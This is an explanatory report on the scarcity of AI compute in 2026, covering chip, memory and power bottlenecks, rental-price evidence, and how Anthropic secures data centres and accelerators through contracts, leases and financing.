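# How AI labs compete for scarce compute, and what selling compute does to a lab's standing

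## What is compute, and why is it scarce?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run artificial-intelligence models. The industry measures it in chips, chip-hours, gigawatts of electric power, or dollars. Frontier labs, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available, need more compute than they can get. OpenAI needs it for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, and xAI for Grok. Some of these companies also own data centres and can rent their machines to anyone, including direct rivals. An hour of chip time rented to a rival is an hour the owner can't use for its own models, so the owner has to decide whether the rent is worth the loss. That decision would be easy if the owner could just buy more chips, but for the most part it can't, at least not soon.

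### What an accelerator does

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into lists of numbers and multiplies them by tables of weights, layer after layer. When a table W multiplies a list x, each number in the result is a sum of products from one row, such as y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + …. All the rows can be computed at the same time. A table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications, and a large model uses many such tables for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of cores that can do almost anything. An accelerator is less versatile but has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

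Those units sit idle while they wait for data, so designers put stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. A good part of the present compute scarcity comes from a shortage of that memory.

Frontier work also needs thousands of accelerators working in step. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, called a chip's peak speed a vanity metric in a 2026 interview, which 张 reported in Chinese in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*. Among 100,000 accelerators something is always broken, and one failure can send the whole job back to its last saved state. Google prefers to measure "goodput", the work that counts towards an answer, which a count of chips doesn't show.

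Labs use accelerators for research and for serving. Research compute goes to experiments and to training, in which the machines process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights a little at each step. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told the Cheeky Pint podcast in April 2026 that he still found it strange to run a data centre for months and end up with a flat file, according to PPC Land. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer customers' requests. Each request takes accelerator time, so the need for serving compute grows with the number of users and how much they ask. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought that serving capacity had begun to matter more than the compute used to create the model, because it determines how many people the model can reach. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves,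 increase the need further. Vahdat pointed out that a person at a chat window stops to read and think between messages, while an agent can send its next request within milliseconds.

Training and serving use the same arithmetic. Training runs the serving calculation, then works backwards through it to find how each weight should change, so the same chip can do both. In 2026 Google split its TPU into two chips for the first time, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, because Vahdat expected serving to take half or more of all compute demand. Each chip can still do the other's job, with some loss of performance. Otherwise, he said, Google would have had to predict the mix of training and serving over the hardware's six-year life.

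Location somewhat limits how easily a company can switch compute between training and serving. Training works best at single sites of around a gigawatt, because distance slows the traffic between accelerators, while serving works best at smaller sites close to users. A company that switches a big training site to serving loses some efficiency but doesn't have to buy anything.

### From a decision to a working data centre

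TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the chips for nearly every advanced accelerator. It prints them on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Because of these lead times, he had said in January on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's 2026 budget, then $52 billion to $56 billion, would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029.

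In July TSMC raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, its finance chief said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). More spending can add some capacity within a year. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre generation to the newer and scarcer 3-nanometre one, shifting work between generations, and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. More spending hardly speeds up new fabs. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that in October Wei brought forward the start of volume production at the second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter, a gain of a few months at most. He also announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028. That is well under two years away, so TSMC had probably started the groundwork before the announcement, which makes announcement dates a poor guide to lead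 times.

Next, TSMC packages the chip by mounting the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. Customers keep asking for larger assemblies. Packaging grew from about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to a little over 10% in 2025, and 10% to 20% of the company's 2026 budget goes to packaging, testing, mask-making and similar work. In April, Wei described a pilot line for a cheaper large format, but production is still a couple of years off.

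The memory comes from other companies, such as SK hynix, a South Korean supplier of HBM and of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Its managers told investors in October 2026 that it had in effect no output of either left to sell before the end of 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). They expect the shortage to last through 2030. They think new plants won't fix it quickly, because HBM takes more manufacturing effort than simpler memory and finer production methods no longer add as many bits as they used to. Some buyers are cutting their HBM stacks from twelve layers to eight to spread the limited supply over more accelerators.

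Suppliers' caution also contributes to the scarcity. Asked about the risk of a glut, SK hynix's managers said they would build the shells of new plants early but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company had just earned an operating margin of 80%, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. That margin gives it little reason to hurry towards lower prices, although its managers' remarks don't show that they are deliberately holding back supply.

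Accelerators and memory then go into servers, along with CPUs, storage and network equipment. Memory now makes up more than 75% of the cost of an AI server's parts, according to the SEMICON Taiwan abstract of a talk by Nikhil Cherian, a supply-chain director at Google Cloud. At that share, a 20% rise in memory prices adds about 15% to the cost of the parts. Agents have made CPUs scarce as well, because CPUs run the code that processes each result, determines the next step and fetches whatever the model needs. Most CPU designers are also TSMC customers, so their orders go to the same fabs.

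Google used to plan a data centre to last 20 to 30 years and house several generations of hardware. A storage rack draws perhaps 10 to 40 kilowatts, Vahdat said, while an AI rack now draws hundreds, so a gigawatt can power only a few thousand AI racks. An older hall may therefore be of little use for the newest machines, even if it has plenty of floor space. Google increasingly designs the hall and the hardware together.

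Then the site needs electricity. Google would rather connect to the grid than run its own plant, because reaching 99.99% reliability on its own would mean building twice the generating capacity it needs. It plans with utilities years ahead and pays for the extra transmission lines and substations. In an example Vahdat gave, Google wants a gigawatt in a certain year but the utility can deliver only 700 megawatts. Google might then build solar panels and batteries to fill the gap, and later send power back to the grid in the hottest months. In a talk that Latitude Media (2026) summarised, he called on-site generation a "bridge" to a grid connection. Google also accepts less than the traditional 99.999% reliability for some work, in exchange for twice the computing capacity. Another option is to link several sites. In a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, a conversation with Google Cloud and Cisco,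 one speaker expected linked sites to be as much as 800 or 900 kilometres apart, because no single place would have enough power.

Money can ease power shortages a fair amount in the short run, at least for a company rich enough to generate its own power. Permits are harder to speed up. Pichai complained that they were slow even in Texas, Nevada and Montana, which welcome building, and some places have put a moratorium on data centres.

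### Which limit binds

A data centre's scarcest input limits how much computing it can do, so extra chips don't help if there isn't enough power to run them. Google's leaders give different answers about which input is scarcest. Pichai named memory as the main limit in the near term and wafer output as the deeper, "fundamental" one. He thought power and permits were more solvable. Vahdat named power as the main limit. He said Google knows roughly how to solve its other problems given time, but power will remain a constraint for years.

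Pichai and Vahdat may disagree less than it seems, because Pichai was mostly talking about 2026 and 2027 and Vahdat about the long run. At a Cisco event earlier in 2026, Vahdat also named memory as a recurring bottleneck and cited a forecast by Intel's chief executive that HBM would stay in short supply until the end of 2028, according to Fintool, an investor-research site.

Wei's evidence supports Pichai's answer. When he asked the big cloud companies about electricity, they told him that they had started work on it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". These customers want more wafers from TSMC, which gives them a reason to say this. By June he was describing a wider problem, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*, reported that power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers were all under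 strain. TSMC has since sent its own staff to inspect data-centre construction and power supply in the United States. In October it still found demand above supply after allowing for power and for customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. This evidence applies mainly to the largest buyers, who secured their power long ago. Vahdat's answer may well be a better fit for a newcomer with no place in a utility's queue.

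Next year's supply is mostly settled. A fab that opens in 2027 was decided on in about 2024 or 2025, so an order that a lab places in December 2026 comes too late to change it. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, and its managers expect 2027 to be tighter than 2026. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand will then widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests. Alphabet expects capital spending of more than $200 billion in 2026, up from about $30 billion a year before the build-out, and Pichai still described it as supply-constrained.

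The supply of hardware is nearly fixed, but the output a lab gets from it can grow much faster. Google has to double the number of tokens it serves about every six months, Vahdat said, and most of that growth comes from better software and more efficient models. Chips already in use can also change hands. Pichai compared the situation to musical chairs and thought it limits how far any one lab can pull ahead, since all labs draw on the same industry-wide supply. For the next year or two, a lab that needs much more hardware than it has under contract must get most of it from someone else's share.

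### Who owns and who rents

| Type | Builds frontier models | Where its compute comes from | Rents compute to others | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated company | Yes | Mostly its own | It can | Google, SpaceX (owner of xAI), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta |
| Model-only lab | Yes | Mostly rented | No | Anthropic |
| Cloud provider | Sometimes | Mostly its own | Yes, as a large business | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
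| Neocloud | No | Its own chips, often in leased buildings | Yes, as its main business | CoreWeave, Lambda |

The types overlap. Amazon, Microsoft and Google appear twice because each sells computing to the public and also trains its own models, and this double role makes their choices hard. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, first built data centres for their own use. OpenAI is closest to the model-only labs because it grew using capacity rented from Microsoft. In China, Alibaba resembles Google, with a large cloud business and its own family of models, Qwen.

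Ownership also has several layers. Microsoft, one of the largest companies renting out computing capacity, has rented a lot of it from CoreWeave. Google rents out Nvidia's hardware as well as its own TPUs, and in 2026 delivered a cluster of Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines to Ineffable Intelligence, an AI start-up. A lab such as Anthropic can only move the chips it rents between training and serving. Google can do the same with its own chips, or charge Anthropic to use them.

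## How good is the evidence of a shortage?

Much of the case for scarcity so far has come from people who sell chips, memory or cloud capacity, and they have an interest in describing demand as endless. To an economist, a shortage exists when customers who would pay the going price can't get capacity. If rents double but anyone who pays can have chips next week, compute is expensive but there is no shortage. A seller who reports strong demand may be meeting all of it. Better evidence is a buyer who offered the going price and couldn't get chips, or a seller who chooses among buyers by something other than price, such as who pays years in advance.

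Labs rent chips from cloud providers in one market and sell AI services to users in another. A lab can run short of capacity for its subscribers while chips are available to rent, if subscriptions bring in too little to pay for them. The usage limits that users complain about are the evidence most people have seen, but they are only indirect evidence of a chip shortage.

### Limits on users

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic tightened Claude's limits during its busiest hours. Users' allowances for each five-hour session began to run down faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The change covered the free, Pro and Max plans but did not affect weekly allowances. Thariq Shihipar, of Anthropic's technical staff, estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, and about 2% of those on the largest Max plan.

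Other labs were rationing too. Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand the previous November, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI set daily limits for its Plus subscribers and dropped its video model, Sora, partly to free compute.

Anthropic's troubles had more than one possible cause. Newswav's *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges* quotes its product chief as saying that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in March. OpenAI's revenue chief blamed poor planning, calling Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo that Fortune (2026) cited from CNBC. OpenAI competes for the same customers, so the memo is hardly neutral, but it could still be right. From outside, a lab that underestimated its own growth looks much like a lab caught in an industry-wide shortage. The difference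 is whether it can rent enough extra chips within a few weeks.

Some of the complaints had little to do with capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that in late April Anthropic traced a drop in the performance of its coding tool, Claude Code, to three engineering mistakes and reset all subscribers' limits. Anthropic had also denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand.

The limits may also reflect how subscriptions are priced. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a few people running agents all day can use far more compute than they pay for. According to Fast Company Middle East, around the time of the new limits Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to power OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, and pushed them towards its metered service, which charges by the token. OpenAI moved its coding app, Codex, to token pricing in the same weeks. Customers willing to pay by the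 token could still buy, so they faced no shortage in the strict sense. In *Starving Genies*, the software engineer Beck went further, arguing that the labs were deliberately slowing demand. He thought chips couldn't be the reason, because Google, Amazon and Anthropic all cut limits at the same time, even though Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement.

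Beck's argument about chips is weak. TSMC makes the chips for Google's and Amazon's accelerators as well as Nvidia's, so we would expect a shortage there to affect all three and lead to simultaneous cuts. Underpricing is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for the timing of the limits. If heavy subscribers were simply unprofitable, Anthropic would have gained by limiting them at midnight as well as in the morning. Instead, from 13 to 28 March, it had doubled session allowances outside the busy hours (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). It probably had too few chips for the morning and spare ones at night.

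Later events support this. The technology blogger Alderson (2026) reports in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that in early May Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that apparently wasn't needed for Grok, and reversed the limits. This is the closest the evidence comes to an experiment, since the limits went away when more compute arrived. It also means that a lab with money needed a little over a month to find a very large amount of capacity in the middle of the crunch.

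Google owns most of its compute and still restricted access to Gemini 3, so bad planning at Anthropic can't explain every limit. However, Google's restriction is weak evidence of a shortage because it applied to free users, who aren't offering to pay the going price.

Price also keeps many companies from using as much AI as they had planned. Cloudera, which sells data software, found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*). Those organisations could get the tokens but didn't want to pay for so many. Cloudera benefits from this finding, because companies can run its software on their own machines instead of renting from a cloud. Still, it suggests that many customers go without AI because of its price rather than a shortage.

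### Rents

Rental prices are more direct evidence about the chips themselves. The best-documented accelerator is Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation that preceded the Blackwell chips (B200 and B300). The table shows the price in dollars of renting one H100 for an hour, from the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. The index blends prices from many sellers and gives the most weight to the big cloud providers. The ranges cover the middle half of the market by price.

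| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
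| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Companies rushed to buy H100s during the 2023 shortage, and once the chips arrived, rents fell by more than half. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* put the cost of setting up and running an H100 at $50,000 or more, and calculated that an owner had to charge over $2.85 an hour on demand to beat the stock market. By October 2025 many owners were getting less than that, and it was reasonable to expect rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

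The midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and from February nobody could rent an H100 on demand. Yet the composite index hardly moved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that sellers of on-demand capacity post a fixed price and seldom change it, so when demand rises the machines fill up first and the price rises later, if at all. The posted price alone would therefore not have revealed the shortage that winter, even though an unchanged price with nothing left to buy at it meets the definition of a shortage.

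In the same report, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a modest 64 Hopper chips had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, although the chip had been widely expected to lose value. By July only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the full contract value in advance, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Full prepayment makes a rental more expensive than its hourly rate suggests and excludes buyers who can't raise the cash.

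SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the GPU market. It helps labs find GPUs to rent and sells its price data to investors, and the neoclouds it surveys have an interest in reports of rising rents. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, relayed a report from China that the rise was more moderate than 40%. In that report, H100 rents went from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000, but the later figure includes the cost of rack space, so the two aren't directly comparable. The same report also described an H200 system, bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, whose value had risen to 3 million yuan after more than a year. Used computers don't normally gain value, but US export controls restrict supply in China, so prices there are a poor guide to prices elsewhere.

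Demand was only part of the reason rents rose. Server makers raised their prices by more than the rise in memory costs, so some operators delayed or dropped new clusters, which kept capacity off the market. Customers with on-demand machines refused to give them back because they feared they wouldn't get others. This hoarding makes a shortage worse than the underlying demand alone would, and it can reverse quickly once customers holding spare machines stop being afraid.

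Reported rents for Blackwell chips have risen more sharply, but the figures are less reliable. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later on the Ornn index, with jumps around the release of major models. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price at $9.52 in the week to 28 November. The April and November figures come from different measures, so they don't show that rents almost doubled, although rents had very likely risen a lot.

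EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. In mid-October, an index of completed neocloud rentals put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised rate was $3.53. Compared with the March contract price of $2.35, the advertised rate is 50% higher and the completed-rental rate is 17% higher. Neither is a proper comparison, because the March price is for year-long contracts and the October prices are not.

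### What the sellers say

Sundar Pichai said that customers asking Google now for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He was speaking on the Big Technology Podcast, in an episode published on 20 October 2026. He thought the whole industry was in the same position, and that every company would have liked to plan for twice as much. He said that Google's compute at the time of the interview was the result of decisions made in 2024, and that the boom in agents hadn't happened even a year before the interview.

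The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, also asked Pichai about a remark attributed to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that cloud capacity was sold out until 2028. According to *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙, 2026), Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, had said on a podcast that Jassy told him this. Pichai found it reasonable. The remark may be true, but Pichai was only giving his opinion of a secondhand account, so the exchange adds nothing to his own statements and shouldn't count as a second source.

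Both men benefit if people believe there is a shortage. Alphabet's shareholders worry less about its spending if customers are queuing, and customers who expect a queue sign contracts earlier and for longer. Google also causes some of its queue by serving its own AI lab first. Pichai gave no figure for the customers turned away or the revenue lost.

On the other hand, he was admitting that Google couldn't serve people who wanted to pay it, which salesmen don't usually volunteer. He also said that Google had leased short-term capacity from others over the past year to help some of its customers. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than the rest of the interview, because Google would have no reason to rent capacity if it had enough of its own.

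Cloud companies usually cite their backlog, the value of signed contracts still to be delivered, as evidence of a shortage. Google Cloud's was $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about five years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $24.8 billion. But a big backlog can also mean that customers have signed long contracts that start in 2028. "Sold out" only means that somebody has paid or promised to pay for the chips, and the buyer may not be using them.

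### What Anthropic tells investors

Statements in a share-sale filing carry more weight than podcast remarks because investors can sue over false ones. Anthropic says in its filing that it buys short-term compute in periods of high demand. In the amended version of 2 November 2026, it reported spending $5.0 billion on such compute in the third quarter and told investors that it costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. Compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations.

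SpaceX's filing provides a partial cross-check. It lists an unnamed customer that paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic. Neither company confirms the link.

Alderson's figures for Colossus 1 allow a rough estimate of the premium. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 220,000 GPUs, or about $7.80 per GPU-hour. Alderson guessed that most of them are H100s and H200s. If so, Anthropic is paying more than three times the March price for a one-year contract. Getting a whole working site at short notice is worth something, but the premium is still very large.

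The filing is better evidence of high prices than of a shortage. Anthropic wanted compute in the summer of 2026 and found some at $7.80 an hour. It probably would have had to wait a year or more to get the same chips at the multi-year price. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is closer to the strict definition of a shortage.

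Part of the premium also comes from Anthropic's caution. In one of its arrangements, Anthropic Direct, the company secures data-centre space early but waits to commit to accelerators until it is more certain how many it needs. This avoids paying for chips it can't use, but it means paying short-notice prices if demand exceeds expectations, as it did when quarterly revenue rose 47% in three months. Anthropic also has reason to stress the shortage to investors, because a loss looks better if it comes from having too many customers than from prices that don't cover costs.

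### Spare capacity

By late November 2026, reports had begun to point away from a shortage. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Michael Parekh wrote in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rental price from $15.50 an hour to about $11. He expected new curbs on Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia chips remotely in South-East Asia, to free up more chips. Meta reportedly has spare capacity too.

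The 29% cut is large, but $11 is still more than double the spot rent Tunguz found for a B200 in April, so rents were coming down from a peak. H100 and H200 rents rose in the same week. In a general glut, rents for these older chips ought to fall first, since renters could move up to better ones cheaply. One week of prices is weak evidence, though.

Anthropic was returning chips about a month after dpa-AFX reported that it was struggling to get enough capacity. Price can explain this apparent contradiction. A lab may want more chips at $3 an hour but none at $15, because at that price the rent would exceed what its customers pay. Anthropic had told investors that it meant to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrived, and Cape Fear Advisors had guessed at the start of November that it would drop the SpaceX contracts first. On this account, the returned chips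 aren't a sign of weak demand for Claude. They do weaken the claim that compute is simply unavailable, because Anthropic chose to give some up.

Unsold servers might mean that demand is weak, or that willing buyers can't get financing, data center space or power. By July, SemiAnalysis thought financing was becoming one of the biggest obstacles to new compute. Pichai accepted that a bottleneck in any one input could leave other equipment piling up for a while. Rental prices for running machines are a better test of whether compute is scarce, because those machines already have power.

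Rents for machines already running seem to depend on cluster size and network speed. Elon Musk said in early December that rents for large clusters with fast links were rising sharply, and that capacity for 1,024 or more GPUs was insufficient even at a premium, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). He said rents were falling for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast networking. Musk's company rents out very large clusters, so he has an interest in saying their rents are rising. But saying that smaller clusters are getting cheaper doesn't help him with his smaller customers, and it agrees with The Information's reporting.

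One company can easily have spare GPUs while another is short of them. A thousand GPUs spread across ten buildings can answer chatbot questions but can't train a large model together. Contracts also tie up machines for years, so a firm that overestimated its needs in 2024 may still hold machines while a firm that underestimated goes without. A firm with spare chips may not want to help a rival, or may keep them in case it needs them next year. Renting and subletting move spare machines to firms that need them, but that takes time. About six weeks passed between Anthropic's new limits and the Colossus deal.

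In December 2026 a company that needs a few hundred GPUs can probably rent them for less than in October. But a lab probably can't get tens of thousands of linked accelerators for 2027 at anything close to the price of a multi-year contract.

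## How do AI labs secure chips and data centres?

A lab that wants tens of thousands of linked accelerators for 2028 has to arrange them now. It can sign a long contract with a cloud provider, lease chips and buildings directly, take investment from a supplier and promise to buy from it, order from a neocloud, or rent at short notice. Cheaper options generally take longer and are harder to back out of.

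Anthropic uses all of these routes, and it had to disclose many of the terms to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and listed on 19 November. Several amounts changed between drafts, so the figures below are dated where it matters.

### Long contracts with cloud providers

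A lab can commit to spending a minimum amount over several years with a provider that builds, powers and repairs the machines. OpenAI gets most of its compute this way, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI.

These contracts are usually take-or-pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which says Anthropic must spend the minimum "regardless of actual usage". In the draft of 2 November, its minimum with Google was $121.3 billion through July 2033. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of compute by then, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion, apart from some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The Amazon contract works the same way.

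Anthropic can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right may soon be useful, because Microsoft told investors in October that some GPUs it rents from other companies were arriving late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

In return for the commitment, Anthropic pays much less than it would for chips at short notice, but it doesn't necessarily get them quickly. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025, and its minimum spending there began only in November 2026. Anthropic also gives up some control, because the cloud provider runs the data centre and may need the same chips for its own models.

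Anthropic protects its access to compute by using several kinds of chip. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it has written software that spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, which took "years of significant investment". A lab whose models ran well on only one kind of chip would have fewer places to get compute.

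### Leasing the chips and the building

Companies like Google and Meta mostly build and own their sites, which gives them the most control but takes a lot of money up front. Anthropic Direct gives Anthropic close to that level of control without ownership. Its partners find the land and power and run the building, while Anthropic leases the space and the chips. Anthropic chooses the hardware and doesn't share it with other customers.

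Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this purpose. Investors led by funds of Apollo, an investment firm, committed to lend the company $34.5 billion to buy the racks of TPUs. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount they have lent never far exceeds the value of the machines they could seize.

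Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems together with Google, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must then cover any remaining shortfall for the guaranteed lenders, up to a reported $29 billion. Of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, but its lenders are also repaid last if the money runs short. The guarantee can therefore be worth at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

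Broadcom will also lend Anthropic the money to rent chips. Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is 9% a year and is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years. Borrowing this way is expensive, but it lets a lab use chips now and pay for them out of later revenue.

Separate lenders finance the buildings. Epoch AI found that five project companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. With up to $34.5 billion for a gigawatt of TPUs, buildings and chips together come to up to about $45 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50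 billion, according to The Information.

Chips account for about three quarters of the debt, but the building lease lasts longer than the chip leases. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for twenty years and will deliver it during 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If each chip lease lasts five years, Anthropic would fill the site with four successive sets of chips, and the building may be poorly suited to the later racks.

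### Investment tied to orders

Some suppliers invest in a lab and also sell it compute. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to the *Anthropic IPO Preview* from the investment site AllMind. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a similar deal in April. Amazon invested $5 billion with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts.

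According to Zinner's reading of the filing, up to $15 billion of the further money comes in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on a compute milestone in the two companies' contracts, and Google's financing of up to $20 billion, on top of the shares it has bought, also has conditions.

The lab gets cash before its revenue can support such big orders. In exchange, it gives up shares. It also loses some freedom, because a lab waiting for its next $5 billion has a reason to keep buying from the same company.

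The arrangement also makes Amazon's cloud backlog harder to interpret. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, its investment will equal nearly a quarter of what Anthropic must pay it. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of that backlog. Amazon gets shares for its money, so the investment isn't simply a discount, but part of the backlog depends on Amazon's willingness to fund its customer.

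### Short-term rental and neoclouds

Short-term rental is the quickest and most expensive way to get chips. Anthropic's main short-term rental is from SpaceX, and either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic can therefore end the rental once cheaper capacity arrives, but SpaceX can also take the chips back before then.

Like the big cloud providers, neoclouds offer multi-year contracts, but many can't afford to build until they have a customer. A neocloud borrows against the customer's promise to pay, then buys chips and finds a building. The order can fall through if any of these steps fails. In the draft of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that its suppliers' financing could become unavailable and that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

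Anthropic's contract with Lambda has already run into problems. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reported the deal on 31 August. Hut 8, another company from the bitcoin business, is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas, that will provide the capacity. The contract runs for six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*.

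By 10 November Lambda had missed a deadline, and Anthropic had the right to cancel the entire $34.9 billion contract. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reported that Lambda had failed to finish the data centre in time. A completion deadline is unlikely to have fallen within the first ten weeks of the contract. Cape Fear Advisors had found a more plausible condition in the earlier draft, which required Lambda to secure the lease on its building.

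Anthropic told investors that it did not currently intend to cancel its agreement with Lambda. It would probably struggle to find the same capacity elsewhere for the same dates, and it can press Lambda for better terms while it still has the right to cancel.

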